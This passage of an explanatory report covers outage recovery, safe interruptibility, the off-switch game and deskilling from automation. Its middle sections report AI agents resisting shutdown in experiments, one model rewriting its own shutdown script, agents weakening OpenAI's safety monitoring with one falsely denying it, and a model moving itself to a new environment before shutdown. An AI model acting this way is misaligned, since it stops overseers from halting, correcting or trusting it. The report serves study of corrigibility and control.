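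In a simplified example, the manager can renew 1,000 leases a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 20,000 leases need renewal. If the manager works on all of them at once, none would finish before minute 20, so every attempt expires at minute five. If it works in batches of 4,000, each batch finishes in four minutes and the whole job takes 20.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting parts of the manager, which emptied its queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am, but the backlog then slowed the system that connects new virtual servers to the network. Automatic health checks failed on machines that had not yet received their network settings, and the automation took healthy equipment out of service until engineers disabled it at 9:36 am.

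Customers could launch virtual servers normally again at 1:50 pm, 11 hours and 25 minutes after the original fault ended. That fault had lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes. The lease failure fits the definition of "metastable", though AWS does not use the word, because the overload continued after its trigger had gone. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout because they did not need a new lease.

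### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and delivers their traffic, caused an outage with a switch designed for emergencies. Its engineers were gradually introducing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool did not support the change, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch", which disables a misbehaving rule across the whole network within seconds.

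Cloudflare had used the killswitch before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so it returned errors instead of web pages. The bug had gone unnoticed for years. It affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

In this case a rollback worked because the error had left no self-sustaining backlog and reversing the change restored conditions in which the software was known to work. The fault began at 8:47 am, automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 8:50, and engineers reversed the change at 9:11, with traffic back to normal a minute later. Most of those 25 minutes passed before anyone reversed the change, so a faster rollback mechanism would have made little difference. The ability to change every server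 within seconds had also spread the fault widely.

### Designs that limit the damage

Staged changes reach a few servers first and the rest only if those stay healthy. Cloudflare's killswitch bypassed this step, and the company was already planning to bring such settings under gradual release after a similar outage on 18 November. Staging slows releases. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, a software company's blog post, reports that a typical Amazon service takes "four or five business days" to update, which is a long wait for a security fix. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that engineers cannot treat every change with the same caution. Staging also requires old and new versions to work side by side, and it reveals only faults that show up during the early stages. Knight had installed its code in stages over several days, but orders with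 the reused flag did not reach the faulty server until trading began.

Load limits keep a queue from growing long enough to sustain itself. In the retry example, a server that refused new requests once its backlog reached 100 would answer everything it accepted within about three steps, well before any retry. It would also turn away requests that it could have served. Refused customers may try again too, so refusing a request must take much less work than answering it. AWS's limits helped the lease manager recover but left many customers with "request limit exceeded" errors for hours. AWS now plans to limit incoming work in the affected network system based on the length of its queue. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service becomes vulnerable, which could help engineers set such limits.

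A limit that automatically stopped orders could also have helped Knight. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. A strict limit might halt legitimate trading on an unusually busy day, but that would have cost Knight far less than the $460 million it lost.

Isolation confines a failure to one part of a system. AWS divides each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, and avoids changing more than one of a region's zones at a time. A service that runs in three zones and must survive the loss of one needs 50% more capacity than it uses, because the remaining two have to carry the full load. Isolation fails if the parts still share something. The three programs that maintained DynamoDB's addresses ran independently in three zones, but all updated the same list. AWS had chosen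 a single list for the region because it made capacity easier to manage. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, but the copies lagged behind.

A system can also be designed to fall back on a safe setting when a change goes wrong. Cloudflare plans to have its software respond to a faulty configuration by returning to a known good one or letting traffic through unchecked. This would keep websites available, but unchecked traffic might include harmful requests, so some customers may prefer to block everything. Cloudflare (2025) later gave such repairs priority over all its other work.

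Rehearsal tests whether a rollback works before anyone needs it. AWS checks that each software release can be deployed and rolled back safely, and after the October outage it began building tests of the lease manager's recovery. Such tests take engineers' time. They also need realistic loads, because the lease manager collapsed only when it had a very large number of leases to restore. A rehearsal can also do harm if it is not kept separate from live operation. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

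## Can a learning system be interrupted without changing what it learns?

Interrupting a system that learns from rewards might make it harder to interrupt the next time, because the system adjusts its behaviour according to what has raised or lowered its reward, and an interruption usually lowers it. AWS's lease manager, by contrast, did not become harder to restart after engineers restarted parts of it.

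*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. If both jobs take equally long, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. It would learn the same thing whenever people interrupted more than 40% of its trips outside. People interrupted the robot only to keep it out of the rain, but in doing so they taught it to neglect its more important job.

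A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead, because a trip outside would then be worth 1 again. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is also likely to bias what it learns. If rain ruins the boxes, for example, a robot that remembers only dry trips will expect the full reward on a wet day.

According to *Interruptibility*, a 2017 wiki entry on GreaterWrong, an agent that people interrupt "must not learn to avoid future interruptions". The entry treats this as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building AI systems that let their creators correct mistakes in them.

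### Interruptions as the robot's own actions

Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins with how the robot records an interruption. Instead of treating it as something that happens to the robot, they temporarily replace the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with an "interruption policy" such as standing still or driving back inside. The probability that the robot takes a given action is then

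θ × I × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (its probability under the robot's own policy)

Here I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, for instance because an operator has pressed a button, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

A learning method is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruption policy and the rule for starting it, θ can rise towards 1 in such a way that

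(value of the best uninterrupted behaviour) − (value of the robot's learned behaviour) → 0

Both values assume that no more interruptions will occur, so the robot eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

The definition lets θ start below 1 because the robot has to keep exploring. If every interruption took effect from the beginning, the robot might never find out what happens beyond the point where people stop it. In one schedule that works, the robot tries a random action with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and an interruption fails with probability c′/√n. The chance that the robot is free to act and tries a random action is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often,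 even though both probabilities shrink to zero.

This requirement is awkward for an emergency stop. With c′ = 1, an interruption would have a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state, and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c′ makes the stop more reliable but slows learning. An engineer might accept failed interruptions in a simulator, but not with a real robot at the edge of a cliff.

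### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether interruptions distort learning also depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both calculate

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × next value)

where r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. In Q-learning, the next value is the highest estimate for any action in the new state. In Sarsa, it is the estimate for the action that the robot actually takes next.

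Suppose going out to the yard earns the robot nothing in itself. In the yard, fetching a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0, and on half the trips an interruption makes the robot stand still. Without discounting, the two methods assign these values to the decision to go outside.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Next value on a free trip | 1 | 1 |
| Next value on an interrupted trip | 1 | 0 |
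| Long-run estimate for going outside | 1 | 0.5 |
| Choice when sorting indoors is worth 0.6 | Go outside | Stay indoors |

Q-learning is safely interruptible because it estimates the value of going outside from the best action the robot could take there. Sarsa's estimate includes the forced action, so interruptions change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

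Q-learning would not be enough without the earlier step of treating interruptions as actions. If the robot recorded a shutdown as the result of trying to fetch a box, Q-learning would also estimate that fetching is worth 0.5, and the robot would stay indoors.

The proofs for both methods assume a finite number of states, each of which the robot can reach from every other. The robot can therefore reverse any action given enough time, so it can never break itself for good. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must fall slowly enough for later experience to count but fast enough for random fluctuations to average out. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards. The guarantee concerns the limit of endless learning, so the robot may still avoid the yard for a long time first.

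They extend the weaker version of the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist interruption. Nobody could build this agent, because no computer can carry out the calculations it needs, but it shows that a highly capable agent need not resist interruption.

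Acting as though no interruption will ever come is sometimes a mistake. If people switch the robot off at two o'clock every morning, it should put down its load beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong say that such scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible robot also ignores any information an interruption contains. After a hundred rainy days it would still go out in the rain, and someone would still have to fetch it. By contrast, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision to switch a robot off as evidence about what the person wants.

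In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
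2. A faultless human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. Deferring to the human is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.
3. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.
4. Deferring beats acting at once only if 0.6 − e is greater than 0.2, so e must be below 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the human's decision gives the robot information about whether the action is good, at no penalty for waiting.

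The robot has less incentive to defer as it grows more confident that the action is good. If it believes the action is good with probability q, where q is at least one half, acting is worth 2q − 1 and deferring is worth q − e. Deferring is therefore better only if e is below 1 − q, the probability that the action is bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
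|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

### Objections to the off-switch game

People make mistakes, so a confident robot will often calculate that it should bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But higher stakes can restore the incentive to defer. If a good action gains 1 and a bad one loses 10 instead of 1, a robot that is 95% confident gains only 0.45 on average by acting at once, and deferring is better as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time.

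A bigger worry is that the robot decides using its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% confident but should be only 60% confident, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot will act at once, even though at 60% confidence acting is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0.55. The robot therefore has a reason to accept correction in this game only if it can already judge its own fallibility reasonably well.

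In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options, so designers cannot solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything. Consulting the human also takes the human's time. If each consultation counts as a loss of 0.1, the highest tolerable error rate in the original example falls from 40% to 30%.

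Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the action in some other way might disable its off switch, investigate, and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, replacing the original assumptions about both, which it describes as typically unrealistic.

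### Would an AI system resist by default?

The off-switch game is partly a response to an older argument, described in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, that a system will by default resist being switched off if it pursues goals and understands that it cannot achieve them once it is off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI system might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked, partly because the request is a sign that continuing would be harmful. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations. The dispute is over whether they would also resist when continuing would cause a catastrophe, so they might still often resist in ordinary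 work.

Thorstad also objects that some remedies reduce performance. One proposal trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or three in a long one. An ordinary learner would choose the long run and collect three, whereas the indifferent agent would choose each length half the time and average two. This loss may be worth accepting if resistance is a serious danger, so it matters how often real systems resist.

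### Do today's AI agents stop when told?

Neither mathematical result applies directly to AI agents built on language models. Such a model usually does not change while it works, so it learns nothing from an interruption unless its developer later trains it on a record of the event. Developers mostly train these models with policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The models are also not known to weigh probabilities as the robot in the off-switch game does. But training that rewards finished tasks could favour agents that carry on when they should stop.

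Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, but someone stopping an agent in an emergency may not have time to explain.

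A much larger test found lower rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) sent 63,000 stop requests to seven models in the middle of software tasks. The models could check that a request came from their authorised operator. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests while fixing bugs, 3.6% during command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which agents could not check who had sent a request to stop. In some of these tests, they hid an unauthorised request in the data the agent was reading, so the agent should have kept working. The results for command-line tasks show how hard it is to avoid both obeying unauthorised requests and ignoring legitimate ones.

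| Model | Failed to stop, with a way to check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

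These figures can be interpreted using the off-switch game, if a request that may be forged is treated like a human with a high error rate. A means of checking the request lowers that rate. Authentication does not explain every failure, however, because 61% of the failures to stop in the developer sessions came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. The reasons agents gave were often that the task came first or that they had nearly finished, but these may not have caused their behaviour. In 18.5% of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks like simple confusion.

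These tests measure how an agent responds to a request, not whether it would interfere with the means of stopping it. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tested for such interference in an assessment that DeepSeek commissioned. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant tests, or 12% with DeepSeek's safeguards in place. In 80% of the runs without safeguards, it showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. Concordia warned against treating the behaviour as intentional or assuming the percentages apply to ordinary use.

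### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases outside a test in which AI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe.

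OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pursued their tasks too doggedly but were not trying to escape oversight. It said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence fits what OpenAI has written about another of its models, which often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. It also fits the agents that put the task first in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The false denial is harder to explain this way, though an agent might have misreported its work by mistake.

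Critics doubt that over-persistence is harmless. Discussing OpenAI's earlier disclosures in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a model that gets around restrictions to finish its task already shows an early form of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. On this view, an agent can be hard to stop even if it has no wish to survive. The two explanations may still call for different remedies, since clearer instructions should help an agent that misunderstood its task more than one willing to ignore its instructions.

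Another case shows that sensible preparation can be hard to tell from resistance. 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an internal OpenAI model that learned of its coming shutdown from a conversation between staff. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. It wrote handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, then used the key to move itself to a new environment. Operators would want handover notes before a scheduled interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behaviour misaligned, but said that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

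People do not have to rely on a model's cooperation to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model weighs an instruction to stop against other considerations, but the model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. Whoever controls that program can withdraw its permissions or end it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that can stop a conversation in this way. The monitor runs alongside the agent and may notice a problem only after an action has finished, and stopping the conversation does not undo that action. The monitor also has to be working, so an agent that weakens it can delay a stop without refusing one.

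## Why is manual operation hard to resume after long dependence on automation?

After an AI agent is shut down, someone still has to do its work. A plant with forty steam-heated tanks and one operator on the night shift faces the same problem if it has to switch off its controllers. If one person can hold five tanks steady by hand, the plant needs eight operators on that shift, and finding and training the other seven takes far longer than a driver needs to take over from an automated car.

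### How dependence builds up

Manual operation often lapses without anyone deciding to give it up. A plant that automates its tanks needs fewer operators, so it does not replace those who retire. The remaining operators get less practice because the controllers do the work. When a manual valve wears out, the plant saves money by leaving it broken. The plant then adds more tanks, since one person can watch forty almost as easily as twenty. These changes are all reasonable while the controllers work, but they also reinforce each other, because a plant with few people who can use the manual valves has little reason to repair them.

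Returning to manual operation may require much more labor, as breast screening shows. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. With AI, the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the reading workload fell by 44%. A clinic that gave up the AI would therefore need about 79% more reading time to screen the same number of women, and would probably find fewer cancers. If it had let radiologists go, or used the spare time to screen more women, it would have to recruit and train more radiologists before it could go back.

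Rebuilding the capacity for manual operation also has to compete for money with an automated system that already works. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls one version of this a "capacity cascade". Experts leave an institution that keeps moving them to urgent work, and once few remain, restoring their department looks like a poor investment. The paper is a speculative simulation of government around 2049, so it describes a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

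### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The plant's situation is an example of what Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, society and the economy depend on it too heavily to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says the harm is hard to foresee because new technologies are still changing and many of their effects appear only when people use them on a large scale. In the first year of automation, the plant's operators could return to manual control any day but have little reason to. Ten years later, a serious flaw in the controllers may give them a reason when they no longer have the staff to run the plant manually.

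Collingridge advises keeping the ability to change course by preferring decisions that are reversible, flexible and corrigible, meaning that mistakes can be corrected. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He writes that competition, long lead times, large scale and entrenched positions make a mature technology inflexible.

Suppose the plant can buy a controller that works alongside its manual valves or one that is €100,000 cheaper but requires removing them. Returning to manual control would cost €50,000 with the first and €2 million with the second. The cheaper controller is the better buy only if the chance of having to return is below about 5%. Collingridge's advice is most useful when the technology is new, because the plant then has no good way to estimate that chance. If the plant knew from long experience that the chance was 1%, it could reasonably remove the valves.

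One criticism of the Collingridge dilemma is that it encourages people to restrict technologies too early. In Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem the Collingridge dilemma technological determinism* (2018), Thierer treats it as a version of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The implied solution is pre-emptive control. Early restrictions can prevent unforeseen benefits, but keeping the manual valves restricts very little because the plant can still automate every tank. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review the theory in light of later concerns about accountability and public engagement. These concerns complicate the idea of an easy correction, since the managers who remove the valves may not be the people who suffer if the controllers fail.

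### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken unaided skill comes from a Polish study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average and worked at four centres, which introduced an AI system in late 2021 that marks possible growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

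The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 31% lower.

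The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter might explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacks data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the instrument out. The drop was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and these matter more for cancer.

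The results with AI are another reason for caution. When using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before its introduction, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If they had merely come to rely on the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had without it before. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions may have changed too.

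Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

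| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on this explanation. It followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, even though AI remained in use in the other rooms.

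The contrary studies have weaknesses too. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a moderate loss. The Japanese study covers one hospital, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later independent work, but the study included only six doctors.

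So it remains unclear whether a few months of AI use damages unaided detection. Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating in reply to letters about it. These studies also provide little evidence about the plant, whose operators may not have kept a temperature steady by hand for ten years.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of long-term dependence. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

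rate of change of H = α × (H + ε) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

The first part describes learning, at a rate set by α. It contains 1 − D because people learn only from the tasks they still do. They learn faster when they have some skill to build on and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. The second part describes forgetting, at a rate set by β. People forget faster the more they delegate.

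In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and when others around them delegate. This creates a feedback loop, because delegation reduces skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison and leads to more delegation. The "paradox" is that a better tool can leave people less capable.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95. They put the threshold for this decline at about 0.85, though it ranged from roughly 0.82 to 0.92 with other settings. The threshold depends on the random variation, because without it the equations allow a highly skilled group that delegates little to remain stable until K reaches 1.

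The results also depend heavily on how fast people learn (α) compared with how fast they forget (β). If the two rates are equal, people who delegate a fifth of their tasks eventually settle at about 75% of full skill, and people who delegate half settle at about 10%. The second figure is hard to believe, because it implies that a doctor who works without AI every other day would lose about nine-tenths of her skill. If α is ten times β, she keeps about 90%.

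Park and colleagues assumed the form of their equations, and the evidence for it is limited. They chose forgetting rates to match one measured decline in each of four fields: school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying. They acknowledge that some forgetting rate will always fit a single measurement. For colonoscopy, they used the Polish result and treated the whole drop as lost skill. The Norwegian and Japanese results would have given a rate near zero.

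Park and colleagues also fitted the model to the mathematics scores of 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. With three adjustable parameters, the model explained 94.6% of the variation and did better than simpler curves on a measure that penalises extra parameters. But internet adoption is a very rough measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, and scores may have fallen for other reasons. Park and colleagues accept that these data cannot establish causation and that nobody has yet observed the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis.

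### How long relearning takes

Suppose the plant switches off its controllers for good, so that D is zero and nobody forgets. If ε is small enough to ignore, skill follows logistic growth at a rate r:

rate of change of H = r × H × (1 − H)

The time needed to get from skill H0 to skill H1 is then

(1/r) × ln[(H1/(1 − H1)) ÷ (H0/(1 − H0))]

1. From 50% to 90%, the ratio in brackets is 9 ÷ 1, or 9. The time is ln(9)/r, or about 2.2/r.
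2. From 1% to 90%, the ratio is 9 ÷ (1/99), or 891. The time is ln(891)/r, or about 6.8/r.

If r is 0.5 per month, the plant needs 4.4 months in the first case and 13.6 in the second. Getting from 1% to 50% takes about two-thirds of the longer period, because people with almost no skill have little to build on.

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They also write that getting from no skill to half takes about 2,000 time units when α is 0.05, but their own equation gives about 92. If β is also 0.05, losing 99% of a skill through complete delegation takes about 92 units too, so in this example recovery is slow, but not vastly slower than the loss. Skill stays at zero only if people continue to delegate everything.

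People who once had a skill may recover it faster than the model predicts. Margondai and colleagues cite a century of memory research showing that people usually relearn faster than they first learned. They add that this helps little in an emergency, because the skill is missing when people need it. It also doesn't help new employees who never ran a tank by hand. Slow growth from a low level is more plausible for an organisation, where a few experts have to teach everyone else. A plant can speed this up by hiring instructors from elsewhere, unless the whole industry has lost the skill.

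### Practice, drills and reserve staff

The simplest remedy is regular manual work. As Park and colleagues note, the US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots do more flying by hand when their workload is low. In their simulation with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised final skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31, less than a third of full skill. Requiring 40% raised it to only 0.53. If the model is right, one day of practice a week is far too little, but the colonoscopy studies suggest that the model is too pessimistic and that much less practice may be enough. An organisation can find out how much its own people need only by testing them.

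Such tests could be part of ordinary work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals record detection rates with and without AI separately and schedule practice with the AI off, on patients or in simulation. Separate records could reveal a decline in detection without AI before an emergency exposes it.

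A drill tests whether the organisation can use the skills that individuals maintain through practice. The plant might switch off the controllers on five tanks and measure how long the operators take to steady the temperatures and how much product they spoil. It would also learn whether the written procedures match the equipment. A one-hour drill, announced in advance and run by the best operators, would overstate what the night shift could do. A three-day drill would show whether the plant can staff successive shifts. Live drills can cause damage, so it makes sense to begin in a simulator or with a few tanks.

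A stricter proposal would require organisations to prove that they can run a critical system without AI before they let AI run it. For example, they might have to show that their staff can operate it safely for 72 hours. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly argues that rules on human oversight should require a demonstrated ability to override a system, because having a reviewer present is not enough.

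The main advantage of such a requirement is that it applies while the experienced staff are still there and the organisation can still change its plans cheaply, which is when Collingridge thought control was easiest. But a plant that passes with ten tanks and eight operators may later fail with forty tanks and one operator, so it would have to repeat the test periodically and after every major expansion. The rule would also exclude systems that no person could run by hand, such as fast fuel injector pumps, even if they can stop safely when they fail.

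Reserve staff can fill the extra posts, but they are expensive. Running all forty tanks by hand takes seven more operators at any moment. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so the reserve would need about 35, all of them practicing regularly. If the plant planned to keep only ten tanks running and shut down the rest, it would need one extra operator per shift, or about five people. Sharing a reserve among several plants would cost even less, but the reserve would be too small if a fault in software they all use stopped every plant at once.

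### When manual skill costs more than it saves

If automation is safer than people, each hour of manual practice adds risk. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% without it. At those rates, a hospital that did 200 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about 16 more patients than if it always used AI. If this practice prevented a six-percentage-point drop in unaided detection, and the AI broke down during 20 of the other 800 procedures, the preserved skill would help about one patient.

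This calculation is not decisive. It leaves out any growths that the AI misses but skilled doctors notice while using it. The benefit of AI may also be smaller in everyday use. A three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no significant improvement, and neither did the experienced doctors in Norway. If the AI doesn't help, working without it doesn't harm patients. In either case, simulators would avoid most of the harm if the skill carries over to real patients.

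Losing one skill may also make room for another, which Van de Sande and colleagues call "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining and to judge which growths matter. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities they need when the AI is absent or misleading. Margondai and colleagues reply that a calculator replaces one limited function, whereas current AI can replace the judgement people would use to check it. This objection applies more strongly to a general-purpose AI model than to a controller that only moves a steam valve.

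The case for giving up manual operation is strongest when the system has a good fallback state. A lift that breaks down can stop and wait for a mechanic, so a building hardly needs staff who can drive it by hand. If the plant can safely shut off the steam and the inflow, it may lose only the product in its tanks. If a long failure happens once every ten years and costs €2 million in lost product, the average loss is €200,000 a year. A manual crew that costs €600,000 a year would then be a bad investment, even if it prevented the whole loss.

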